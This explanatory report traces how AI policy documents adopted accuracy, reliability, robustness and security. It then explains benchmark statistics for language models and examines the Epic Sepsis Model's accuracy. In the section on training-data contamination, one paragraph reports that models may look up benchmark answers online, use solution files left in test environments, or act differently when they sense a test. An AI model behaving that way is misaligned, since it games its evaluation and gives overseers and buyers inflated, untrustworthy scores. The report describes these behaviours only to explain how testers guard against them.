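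In October 2023, the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, circulated the *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, which called for testing to ensure "robustness, safety and security". The final principles and code of conduct, which the G7 leaders endorsed at the end of that month, replaced "robustness" with "trustworthiness".

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 12 of the treaty, headed "Reliability", requires states to promote the reliability of AI systems and trust in their outputs, and suggests requirements for adequate quality and security. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to improve the accuracy and reliability of the content their systems generate. Their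 services must also be *anquan*, a word that covers both safety and security.

| Document | Which of the four it names | Applied to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2024 revision | Robustness, security | The whole life of a system | Current, not legally binding |
| US guidance on agencies' use of AI, 2025 | Security | Systems that agencies use | Binding on agencies |
| OMB memo on buying language models, 2025 | Accuracy, through benchmark scores | Models that agencies buy | Lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it |
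| G7 code, 2023 | Security; the draft also had robustness | Testing by developers of advanced AI | Voluntary |
| Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | Reliability, security | Measures that states take | Binds states that ratify it, after at least five have done so |
| China's Interim Measures, 2023 | Accuracy, reliability, and security as part of *anquan* | Generated content and the service itself | Binding |

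Security is the most common of the four properties. Accuracy seems to appear mainly in documents about using, buying or selling a particular product, such as the US and Chinese rules, while the OECD and the G7 chose broader words. This is only an impression from a few documents, but it is plausible, because an agency buying a product has a particular task for it and can count the mistakes it makes.

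### Copying

The simplest explanation for the overlap is that the authors borrowed from one another, and there is good evidence of this for some of the documents. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the expert group that drafted the EU guidelines, reports in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that several of the group's members also sat on the OECD's expert group, as did the European Commission. The OECD also adopted the EU group's concept of "Trustworthy AI".

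The OECD group could have borrowed from the EU draft, which AI HLEG published on December 18, 2018. The group met in Paris in September and November 2018, then in Massachusetts in January 2019 and Dubai in February, so the draft was available for its last two meetings.

The OECD text then spread widely. Smuha counts 42 countries that adopted it in 2019, and the G20 countries, including China and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from it that June. The G7 draft's phrase "throughout their entire lifecycle so that they do not pose unreasonable risks" nearly matches the OECD's sentence from four years earlier. The OECD reports that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use its definition of an AI system. NIST's 2022 draft credits the OECD for its definition too.

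In the United States, the law is part of the reason the same properties recur. A 2022 law requires OMB's director to consider the principles of Executive Order 13960 when writing guidance for agencies, according to *Historical and Revision Notes*, CustomsMobile's reprint of notes to the US Code. The phrase "safe, secure, and resilient" in OMB's 2025 guidance is one of the order's principles word for word.

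Smuha had some interest in showing that her group was influential, but the shared membership and the repeated phrases don't depend on her opinion. A bigger problem for this explanation is that the OECD used neither "accuracy" nor "reliability", even though its experts could read a published draft that listed both under robustness, and some of them had helped to write it. Smuha calls the OECD principles "relatively abstract", so the OECD may have kept the heading and dropped the details. If that guess is right, the OECD's "robustness" could be shorthand for the EU's longer list.

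Copying also can't explain where the words first came from. AI HLEG took its five ethical principles, such as doing good and avoiding harm, from a project that had compared six earlier lists. The experts put robustness in a separate list of ten practical requirements, which they said they had derived from the principles. They didn't name a source for robustness.

### Older engineering vocabulary

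Engineers used most of these words long before anyone wrote AI principles. In *Trustworthy AI* (2020), Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, traces part of this history, starting with *Trust in Cyberspace*, a 1999 report from the US National Academies. In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to make "trustworthy computing" a priority, and a company white paper named security, privacy, reliability and business integrity as its pillars. The US National Science Foundation funded a series of research programmes on the subject from 2001 onwards.

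According to Wing, two decades of this work led to a set of six properties: reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. With AI, the set grew to include others, such as accuracy, robustness, fairness and transparency. So reliability and security, two of NIST's four properties, would come from computing in general, while accuracy and robustness would come from machine learning.

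By 2004, the words "accuracy", "reliability", "robustness" and "security" were all available to anyone with a background in software engineering. The 2001 version of ISO/IEC 9126, a standard on software quality, has reliability as a main characteristic and lists accuracy and security under "functionality". *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the vocabulary of dependability, the branch of engineering concerned with systems that people can justifiably rely on. It defines reliability as continuity of correct service, and robustness as dependability despite faults from outside the system.

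However, NIST's later definitions support Wing's division. The definition of reliability that NIST quoted in August 2022 is about "an item", while the one for robustness is about "an AI system". Dependability engineers use "item" for anything from a valve to a power station, and the definition of reliability nearly matches the one in the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary. In the standard that NIST quoted, the definition of reliability seems to come from older engineering, while the definition of robustness seems to have been adapted to AI.

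The EU experts followed the engineering tradition less closely. In their 2018 draft they explained reliability through reproducibility and cited growing awareness of it among AI researchers. A dependability engineer would ask how long the hospital's filter runs before it loses a referral, while the draft's readers would ask whether somebody else could reproduce the developer's results. Wing's short definition of robustness differs too. She describes it as how sensitive the outcome is to a change in the input, which is how NIST had defined reliability in October 2021. The engineering tradition therefore explains why the documents use the same terms much better than it explains what they mean by them.

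It also brought along an idea of proof that fits AI badly. In formal verification, engineers use mathematics to show that a program has a property for every possible input. Wing writes the claim as

E, M ⊨ P

which means that a program M, running in an environment E, satisfies a property P. The property might be that the program never freezes because two of its parts are waiting for each other. For a machine-learning model, she replaces the environment with data:

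D, M ⊨ P

Here D includes data that the model hasn't seen yet. The proof doesn't need to cover all possible data, because a model is only meant to work on the kinds of data that occur in the real world. But someone has to describe those kinds of data in advance, and Wing points out that the description may rest on the same assumptions used to build the model. For example, a software firm that wants to guarantee its filter will catch 80% of next year's spam would have to describe what that spam will look like.

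The right property also depends on how the system is used. Wing gives the example of a system that recognises cars. On the road, it should recognise a car even if its side is dented, but on a factory's quality-control line it should react to the dent. A high robustness score for ignoring dents would therefore be desirable on the road and undesirable in the factory, even for the same model.

### Work for standards bodies

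Governments may also like these properties because engineers can test them, so officials can leave the details to standards bodies. Legislators are unlikely to agree on an acceptable error rate for every kind of AI system, but they can require "appropriate" accuracy and let a technical committee decide what that means. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act does something like this.

NIST reasoned along these lines in 2021, when it grouped the technical attributes by how easily a program could measure them. It also described how experts use their judgment to "flow down" a principle into technical requirements, which engineers later translate into measures of performance. The OECD principles ask governments to promote global technical standards for trustworthy AI.

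The drafting history gives little support to the idea that these properties were chosen because they were easy to test. The OECD's request covers trustworthy AI as a whole, not robustness or security in particular. AI HLEG listed its ten draft requirements in alphabetical order to stress that they were equally important, and it wrote assessment questions for fairness and accountability as well as for robustness. It would hardly have treated them all alike if ease of testing had been its criterion. NIST's argument about measurement came after the OECD, the EU group and the White House had chosen their words, so it can't have influenced them.

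Standards probably did more to keep these terms in policy documents than to introduce them. Once ISO and IEC had published definitions of accuracy, reliability and robustness, NIST could quote them instead of defending its own. But that advantage isn't unique to these properties. OMB's purchasing rules require sellers to report benchmark scores for bias as well as accuracy, so officials are also willing to ask for numbers on a much more contested subject.

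### Political dispute

Accuracy, reliability, robustness and security may also keep appearing in policy documents because few people object to them, whereas people disagree about which groups an AI system should treat equally and what equal treatment requires.

The EU drafting records partly support this. AI HLEG marked two parts of its 2018 draft as unresolved. One covered "critical concerns" such as autonomous weapons, citizen scoring and identifying people without their consent, and the other covered longer-term risks such as self-improving AI. It did not mark the robustness section this way. Smuha recalls that members argued about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could learn any intellectual task a human can, until the last hour of their last meeting.

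More than 500 people commented on the draft, and many complained that it confused ethics with law. In response, the group split the first of its two components of trustworthy AI into "lawful" and "ethical", and kept the second, "robust", as a single component.

Smuha's account suggests that robustness was uncontroversial in Brussels, but it doesn't show that fairness was more controversial, since fairness isn't among the main disputes she describes either.

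The clearest evidence about fairness is the White House's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, which instructed NIST to revise its risk framework and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction doesn't mention accuracy, reliability, robustness or security, or fairness by name, and NIST's published summary still includes "fair with their harmful biases managed" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. But diversity and inclusion are much closer to fairness than to anything in NIST's old technical class, so the instruction fits the idea that the technical properties are politically safer.

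Executive Order 13960 has also survived two changes of president. Trump signed it in 2020. In 2022, under Joe Biden, Congress told OMB to consider its principles, and OMB cited the order in Trump's second term. *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the 2025 guidance has much in common with Biden-era policy, including testing before deployment. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the IAPP that this showed a growing consensus on good practice. But the order's principles on transparency and accountability survived too, so its survival isn't evidence that technical properties are especially likely to last.

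Technical headings can also cover politically disputed subjects. In May 2024 the OECD, of which the United States is a member, added references to misinformation and environmental sustainability to its principles. It put the provision on information integrity under "Robustness, security and safety", a heading that names two of the four properties. Less than fifteen months later, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation and climate change from NIST's framework.

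In 2022, the Chamber of Commerce told NIST that NIST's technical characteristics were generally matters of policy. That claim now looks more plausible for accuracy in language models. OMB's memo on buying language models implements another order from July 2025, which requires models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking includes prioritizing historical accuracy. China's Interim Measures cover the accuracy of generated content in the same article as a duty to uphold "core socialist values".

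To score a model's answers about history, a tester must compare them with answers somebody has accepted as correct. People labelling test data for a spam filter might disagree about a few newsletters, while those labelling it for a language model might disagree about the causes of a war. OMB gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies to include its principles and a way for staff to report outputs that violate them.

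## Accuracy of language models on question sets

US agencies that buy language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, now ask sellers for benchmark scores. A score is usually a single percentage, such as 80% correct on a set of 198 science questions. An agency more likely wants to know how the model would do on similar questions from its own staff, and the score is a much less certain measure of that than of how the model did on the original 198.

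*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) defines two kinds of accuracy and estimates both for 22 language models. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of questions that testers take the test to represent.

The models answered questions from three benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. BIG-Bench Hard consists of reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite has exam-style questions in several languages. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the paper, notes that testers who report one accuracy figure may not make clear which of the two accuracies they mean. The best estimates of the two tend to be about the same percentage, so the difference is easy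 to miss until someone calculates the margin of error.

### Two margins of error for one score

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Suppose a tester asks n questions K times each, marks every answer 1 or 0, and averages all nK marks. Call the model's chance of getting question i right pᵢ. The uncertainty of the average then builds up as follows:

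1. One mark on question i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This is zero if the model always gets the question right or always gets it wrong, and it peaks at 0.25 when the model is right half the time.
2. Averaging K independent runs of the question divides that variance by K.
3. Let W be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all the questions, which statisticians call the within-question variance. The average of all nK marks then has variance W / (nK).

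For benchmark accuracy the calculation stops there, because the questions are fixed and only the model's answers can vary. For generalized accuracy the questions are themselves a sample. Another author would have written a different 198, and some of those sets would have been easier. If B is the variance of the chances pᵢ across the wider population of questions, drawing n of them at random adds B / n:

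Variance for benchmark accuracy = W / (nK)

Variance for generalized accuracy = B / n + W / (nK)

The standard error is the square root of the variance. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

When marks are either 1 or 0, W and B add up to a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy. At 80% accuracy, the sum is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The split between W and B depends on how consistent the model is.

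Suppose a model gets 158 of the 198 questions right, or about 80%, and gives the same answers on every run. W is then 0 and B is 0.16. Its benchmark accuracy has no sampling error, because another run would produce the same 158 correct answers. But the standard error of its generalized accuracy is √(0.16 / 198), or 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval for its accuracy on questions like these is about 5.6 points either way, or roughly 74% to 86%.

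Most models are less consistent than that. Suppose W is 0.04 and B is 0.12, still at 80% on 198 questions:

| Runs per question | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.8 points | ±5.6 points |
| 5 | ±1.2 points | ±5.0 points |
| 50 | ±0.4 points | ±4.8 points |

Running every question 50 times instead of once reduces the margin of error that a buyer probably cares about by less than one percentage point. To halve that margin, the tester needs about four times as many questions.

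Many testers use a shortcut, which is to divide the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. NIST finds that this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy, because it counts the luck of the question draw when there was no draw. A tester who wants the narrower interval has to estimate W, which takes at least two runs per question. A question that the model gets right in four runs out of five, for example, contributes 0.8 × 0.2 × 5/4 = 0.2 to the average. (The 5/4 corrects for having only five runs.)

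Testers can also easily make the interval too narrow by counting repeated answers as separate questions. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a page of test documentation from a company that builds models, describes running all 198 questions five times, which gives 990 answers. Treating these as 990 separate questions would give a margin of 2.5 points at 80% accuracy. For a perfectly consistent model, the true margin for generalized accuracy would still be 5.6 points, because repeating a question provides no information about other questions.

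These margins are large compared with the gaps between leading models. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard dated September 1, 2026, has Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45%, then GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. The gap between first and third is one and a half questions out of 198. (Half questions can arise when a tester averages several runs.)

Comparing the two models' intervals would overstate the uncertainty in the gap between them, because both models answered the same questions and the tester can compare them question by question. But even if their marks differed on only two questions, the gap would be 0.8 points with a margin of error of roughly 1.1. The ranking may be right for these 198 questions and still not show which model is better at graduate science.

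### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Keller and colleagues recommend a method that estimates how able each model is and how hard each question is at the same time. It uses generalized linear mixed models, or GLMMs, which are well established in other fields. A simple version works like this:

1. Treat each mark as the toss of a weighted coin that lands on "correct" with probability p.
2. Convert p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 50% becomes 0, 88% becomes about 2, and 98% becomes about 4. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, but log-odds have no limits, so effects can be added without producing an impossible value.
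3. Set the log-odds equal to the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty.
4. Estimate a separate ability for each language model, which statisticians call a fixed effect. Treat the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, and estimate how wide the curve is. These are random effects, and the method is "mixed" because it has both.
5. Have software search for the abilities and the width of the curve that make the observed marks most probable.
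6. Average each language model's chance of success over the whole curve of difficulties. The result is its generalized accuracy.

A language model with an ability of 2 answers a question of average difficulty correctly 88% of the time. Its accuracy falls to 50% on a question 2 units harder and rises to 98% on one 2 units easier. Because accuracy falls more on harder questions than it rises on easier ones, the model's average over all questions is below 88%. If question difficulty is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the average is about 78%.

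In NIST's results for GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy, followed by averaging several runs per question without a GLMM, and then the shortcut. All three gave similar estimates. The researchers also tested the method on simulated data with known true accuracy, and it recovered the right values.

The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. Every estimate of generalized accuracy assumes that the questions are something like a random sample from a wider population. The simple GLMM also assumes that difficulty follows a bell curve, which would fit badly if half the questions were trivial and the rest nearly impossible. It further assumes that a question is equally hard for every language model, which would be wrong if one had been trained heavily on chemistry. Testers can check some of these assumptions against the data and add terms to the GLMM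 where it fits poorly. If the assumptions are badly wrong, though, the interval will be narrow and misleading.

Few AI evaluators used GLMMs when NIST's paper came out, but other researchers also used them in 2026. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) compares versions of Google's Gemini with a GLMM that lets difficulty vary across 428 test items and their nine subtests. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gives each prompt its own random effect, so that repeated runs of one prompt don't count as independent evidence.

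*Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) uses a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) to compare language models on a literature review task, with a random effect for each paper the models had to read. It finds no strong evidence that four other models, some of them much smaller, perform differently from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A small test can easily miss a real difference, so this result doesn't prove that the models are equally good.

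### What the estimates revealed about the questions

The GLMM also estimates each question's difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. But the question writers' difficulty labels, such as "undergrad - hard" and "expert", hardly predicted which questions the models would get wrong. The typical question was about equally hard for the models under all three labels that NIST compares.

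NIST's two explanations are that different questions may be hard for people and for language models, and that the writers may have misjudged how hard their questions were even for people. Either way, an agency can't assume that a model that does well on "expert" questions will also do well on undergraduate ones.

The method can also separate the two kinds of variance, W and B, for different tasks. A group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard: "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether a logical argument is valid. Difficulty varied more between the penguin questions, some of which were much harder than others, while the models' answers varied more from run to run on the fallacy questions.

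The score of 83% does not show whether the model makes the same mistakes on every run, just as a score of 91% does not show this for a spam filter. The difference matters to a user deciding whether to ask again. At one extreme, a model with an 83% chance of answering each question correctly would be right about 96% of the time if the user took the majority answer from five independent runs. At the other, a model that always gets the same 17% of questions wrong would be no more accurate with the extra runs.

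### Wrong answer keys

None of these calculations can detect a mistake in the answer key. If the key for a chemistry question is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong on every run, and more runs only make the tester more confident in the inaccurate score.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of the questions in GPQA-Diamond, or about 16 of 198, may be invalid, according to the benchmark-tracking site LabIndex. *GPQA*, a page on the tracking site LLM Reference, gives the top score as 96.4%, which Epoch AI measured for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. At that score, the model's answers differ from the answer key on only about seven questions.

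The two figures are hard to reconcile. If 16 questions had no defensible answer, a scientist with perfect knowledge would get the other 182 right and, guessing among four options, about four of the 16, for a score of 94%. Reaching 96.4% would take about nine lucky guesses out of 16, which has a less than 1% chance of happening. There may be fewer bad questions than Epoch AI feared, the model may pick the intended answer even when a question is flawed, or it may have been exposed to some of the answers before the test.

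When models score near the maximum, a few faulty questions can decide their ranking, because a model that reproduces the answer key's errors will outscore one that corrects them. The same questions would hardly matter at 60% accuracy. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA-Diamond on new models because scores have saturated, meaning they are too close to the maximum to distinguish between models.

The difficulty estimates can help find bad questions. If nearly all the strong models miss a question that looks routine, someone should check the answer key. But the GLMM can't distinguish a hard question from one with a wrong key, so a chemist still has to read the question.

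### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it from the web, where many benchmarks are also available. A model trained on a benchmark's questions and answers can score well by reproducing the answers it memorized. This is called data contamination, and it is a form of leakage, like having the same newsletter in a spam filter's training and test sets. It is harder to rule out for language models because the training collection is so large and the tester usually can't inspect it.

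Suppose a model can answer 70% of fresh questions, but its training data contained the answers to 40 of the 198 test questions. It gets those 40 right and 70% of the other 158, for a score of 76%. That figure is correct as benchmark accuracy but overestimates generalized accuracy by six points. The formulas above do not account for this error, because they assume that the test questions resemble the rest of the population, and the leaked ones no longer do.

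*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testers choosing a benchmark to consider whether the model may have been trained on its questions. The network links government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. It also notes that training on a benchmark's format can raise scores, even if the model never saw the questions. The network suggests keeping questions or answers private.

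Some models can also find the answers during the test. The network's examples include searching for benchmark answers online and using solution files left in the test environment. The network recommends cutting off internet access unless the task needs it, and scanning the records for cheating. A model may also behave differently when the wording suggests that it is being tested. Such clues are unlikely in ordinary use, so this too makes the score a worse guide to how the model will perform in practice.

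### What the questions measure

Even with an error-free answer key and no contamination, a test may measure something other than what its name suggests. This is a problem of construct validity, a concept NIST borrowed from the social sciences in 2021 to explain reliability. In NIST's view, many current AI evaluations don't specify precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid.

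The questions in GPQA-Diamond were written with unusual care and designed so that searching the web would help little. According to LabIndex, skilled people without the relevant training scored 34% on the wider GPQA set with unrestricted web access, and experts scored 81.3% on the Diamond subset. The best models score well above the experts. Each question has four options, one of them correct, so blind guessing is right 25% of the time. A working chemist has to decide what to ask and whether the data are any good, without being given a list of possible answers. A score of 95% is therefore strong evidence that a model can pick the right answer to hard science questions, but weaker evidence that it can do science.

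*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of construct validity in language model benchmarks, makes eight recommendations to people who build them. These include defining the phenomenon, measuring only that, preparing for contamination, using statistics to compare models, analysing errors, and justifying the claim that the test measures the phenomenon. Only the one on statistics resembles what NIST did in AI 800-3. The others mostly require arguments that can't come from fitting a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM).

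### NIST's draft practices

NIST's draft AI 800-2, published in January 2026, sets out three groups of practices, for defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft is voluntary and mainly for technical staff. NIST accepts that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, but considers them particularly useful when an organisation is short of time, expertise or money. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, NIST says testers should report confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims.

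AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. Comments closed on March 31, and in July the International Network's guidance, which builds on AI 800-2, still linked to the initial public draft. NIST has since moved on to other kinds of evaluation and is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft about "uplift", or how much an AI system improves what people can do.

The network's guidance shows how many choices affect a single accuracy percentage. The tester chooses the wording of the prompt, how much reasoning the model may do before it answers, how many times to ask, and how to combine the results. Counting a question as correct if any of five attempts succeeds measures something different from averaging the five results. If another language model marks the answers, the tester should compare its marks with human ones on a representative sample.

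A model's score can fall without its developer or the tester changing anything, because the company that hosts the model also makes choices that affect its answers. Hosts may compress a model to save money or limit how much text it can take in, and two hosts can offer the same model with materially different capabilities. The way a host groups requests can also change the answers, even when the tester has set the model's randomness to zero.

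Testers often adjust prompts to get the best out of a model. If they do this on the same questions they use for the final score, the score will overstate the model's accuracy. To avoid this, the network suggests setting aside a few questions for exploration, using 70–80% of the rest for tuning, and keeping 20–30% for the final score. On GPQA-Diamond, that leaves about 40 to 60 questions for the final score. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error for generalized accuracy on a single run then grows from 5.6 points to between 10 and 12. The network calls these shares a rule of thumb, and a tester with so few questions might be better off tuning on another benchmark.

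Most criticism of AI 800-2 concerns what it leaves out. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks for reliability to be added because accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group, tried out the draft by testing whether language models that recommend houses to buyers steered them by race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations signed, concludes that the highest-stakes decisions come at the start, when testers choose what to measure and why. A tester could follow every later practice and still miss discrimination if no question in the benchmark tests for it.

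The letter asks NIST to explicitly require tests for discrimination, with results broken down by protected group. It also reports that automated scoring in the housing test missed invented answers and faulty prompt templates, which people found only by going through the raw data. It adds that the test would break if the company behind the scoring model withdrew it.

NFHA campaigns on fair housing, so it was likely to want more about discrimination, and it doesn't report in its letter how often the automated scoring failed. But its complaint about scoring fits the International Network's advice to check automated scores against human ones. In 2021 NIST had used ease of automatic measurement to decide which properties counted as technical, but the network warns that deciding to automate can push testers towards measuring whatever a machine can easily score.

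### Tests on unseen data

The simplest defence against contamination is to keep the questions secret. NIST (2026) announced a service that does this in July, called the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations can submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers can submit models. NIST runs the models on the data in its own closed environment, so developers never see the questions.

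AITE started with three tasks, all involving images. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the number of trials for each, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* lists scores for one unnamed example model. Lower scores are better on all three metrics.

| Task | Trials | Metric | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the state of a quantum dot, a tiny device that traps electrons | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
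| Check whether software has correctly identified genetic variants | 10,000 | Average of the two error rates | 0.561 (0.549–0.572) |
| Spot a public safety event in three video frames | 3,000 | Weighted combination of the two error rates | 0.069 (0.031–0.104) |

The two error rates are the false positive rate and the false negative rate. On the genetics task, a coin toss would average 0.5, so the example model did slightly worse than chance. With 10,000 trials, the difference is unlikely to be random variation. The public safety result is much less precise relative to its size, since the top of its interval is more than three times the bottom.

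NIST publishes an interval with every score, as its researchers recommend. But each of the first three tasks uses a different metric, so nobody can average the scores into an overall accuracy or say which task the model does best. The hope in 2021 was for measures that worked the same way regardless of a system's purpose. People chose the metrics for these three tasks, although NIST intends to automate AITE fully eventually.

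Keeping an answer key secret also prevents outside researchers from checking it for errors, which they could do with GPQA-Diamond because they could read it. They have to trust the data provider and NIST to have got the labels right.

The programme is still small. NIST (2026) describes a four-phase road map and hopes to reach hundreds of tasks and datasets. The pace will depend on its capacity and on how many organisations take part. For now, NIST's *FAQs* advise against expecting similar results on new data and tasks. NIST thinks that with many more datasets, "some generalization of results might be possible in some circumstances".

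## Accuracy of a sepsis warning model outside its developer's data

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital alarm, on their own patients and found it much less accurate than its developer had reported. The developer, Epic Systems, is a US company that makes medical records software. Epic released a better version in 2022, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one in August 2025. Several groups have tested one version or the other, so it is possible to work out roughly which causes of the accuracy gap the developer could have changed, which the hospitals controlled and which neither controlled.

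### What the model predicts

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection, in which the reaction damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. Doctors can usually identify sepsis afterwards, but often not while it is developing.

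The first version of the model uses the patient's electronic record to recalculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. In Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the Michigan researcher Karandeep Singh describes the score as the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. The model is a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient and converts the total into a probability. The penalty keeps the weights small during training to limit overfitting. Epic built the model from data on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and every hospital got the same weights.

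Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold, which each hospital sets. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and that a committee at Michigan's hospital chose 6. If the score is a percentage chance of sepsis, a hospital that sets the threshold at 6 is accepting many false alarms.

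### The 2021 test at Michigan

Singh and his colleagues used records from 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Epic hadn't used any Michigan patients to build the model. The researchers used only scores from before sepsis began, and they left out stays in which the model could have sent live alerts, since an alert might have changed the patient's treatment. They classified a stay as sepsis if it met the federal surveillance criteria, or if it had a diagnostic code for sepsis along with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours.

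At a threshold of 6, the published totals give this confusion matrix:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, was 33%, so the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Precision was 12%, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) gives 15 instead of eight, but eight matches both the counts and Singh's figure. The number rises to 109 if staff recheck patients at every alert and look only for sepsis in the next four hours.

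Epic had reported its results as an AUC, which here is the chance that a patient who developed sepsis has a higher score than one who didn't. A tester calculates it by comparing every such pair of patients, counting a tie as half a pair. Suppose three patients with sepsis score 4, 7 and 12, and four patients without it score 1, 3, 5 and 9. The patient with sepsis scores higher in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

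Epic reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis warning model, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The Michigan researchers measured 0.63. Guessing would score 0.5, so the model's advantage over chance at Michigan was at most half what Epic had reported.

The university described this as "correctly sorting patients on their risk of sepsis just 63% of the time", which is easy to mistake for ordinary accuracy. At a threshold of 6, the model's accuracy was 80%, while an alarm that never went off would have been 93% accurate.

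A hospital might still want the model for catching sepsis patients whom doctors are slow to treat, but it flagged about a fifth of them. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics by three hours after onset. Of the 1,709 patients it missed, 60% got timely antibiotics anyway, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Adding the other 40% to the 183 flagged patients gives a total of roughly 870 with late or no antibiotics.

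### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the set-up "hypothetical" and said the threshold was too low for ordinary doctors and nurses, though suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It also said the model would probably have identified the 183 patients if the hospital had used it in real time. In Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), two of the company's clinicians added that predictive models need local tuning and that every health system had a tool to check the sepsis model on its own patients.

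The complaint about the threshold is weak. Six was within Epic's suggested range and was the value Michigan used in practice. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more sepsis cases than the 67% missed at six, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

The 183 patients are a better argument for using the model, since some of them might have been treated sooner, but the hospital would have received about 38 alerts for every such patient.

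Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, in which the system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. Fewer deaths would matter more than a higher AUC, but Epic stresses that hospitals introduce the model along with new clinical routines, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the predictions.

### What counts as sepsis, and from when

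Much of the disagreement was about how to determine which patients had sepsis and when it began. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and timed its onset by when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that hospitals bill differently and that clinicians miss some cases. In his view, Epic had built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. He also said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently.

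The timing of the scores matters because the patient's record includes treatment, and the model's score goes up when a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University had obtained results in line with Epic's claims. In Relias Media's *Two Similar Studies, Two Different Conclusions*, Singh suggests that this was because they included scores from after sepsis had developed.

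Kamran and colleagues later measured how much the choice of predictions affects the model's score. They scored the same model three times on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, counting a different set of its predictions each time.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
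| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

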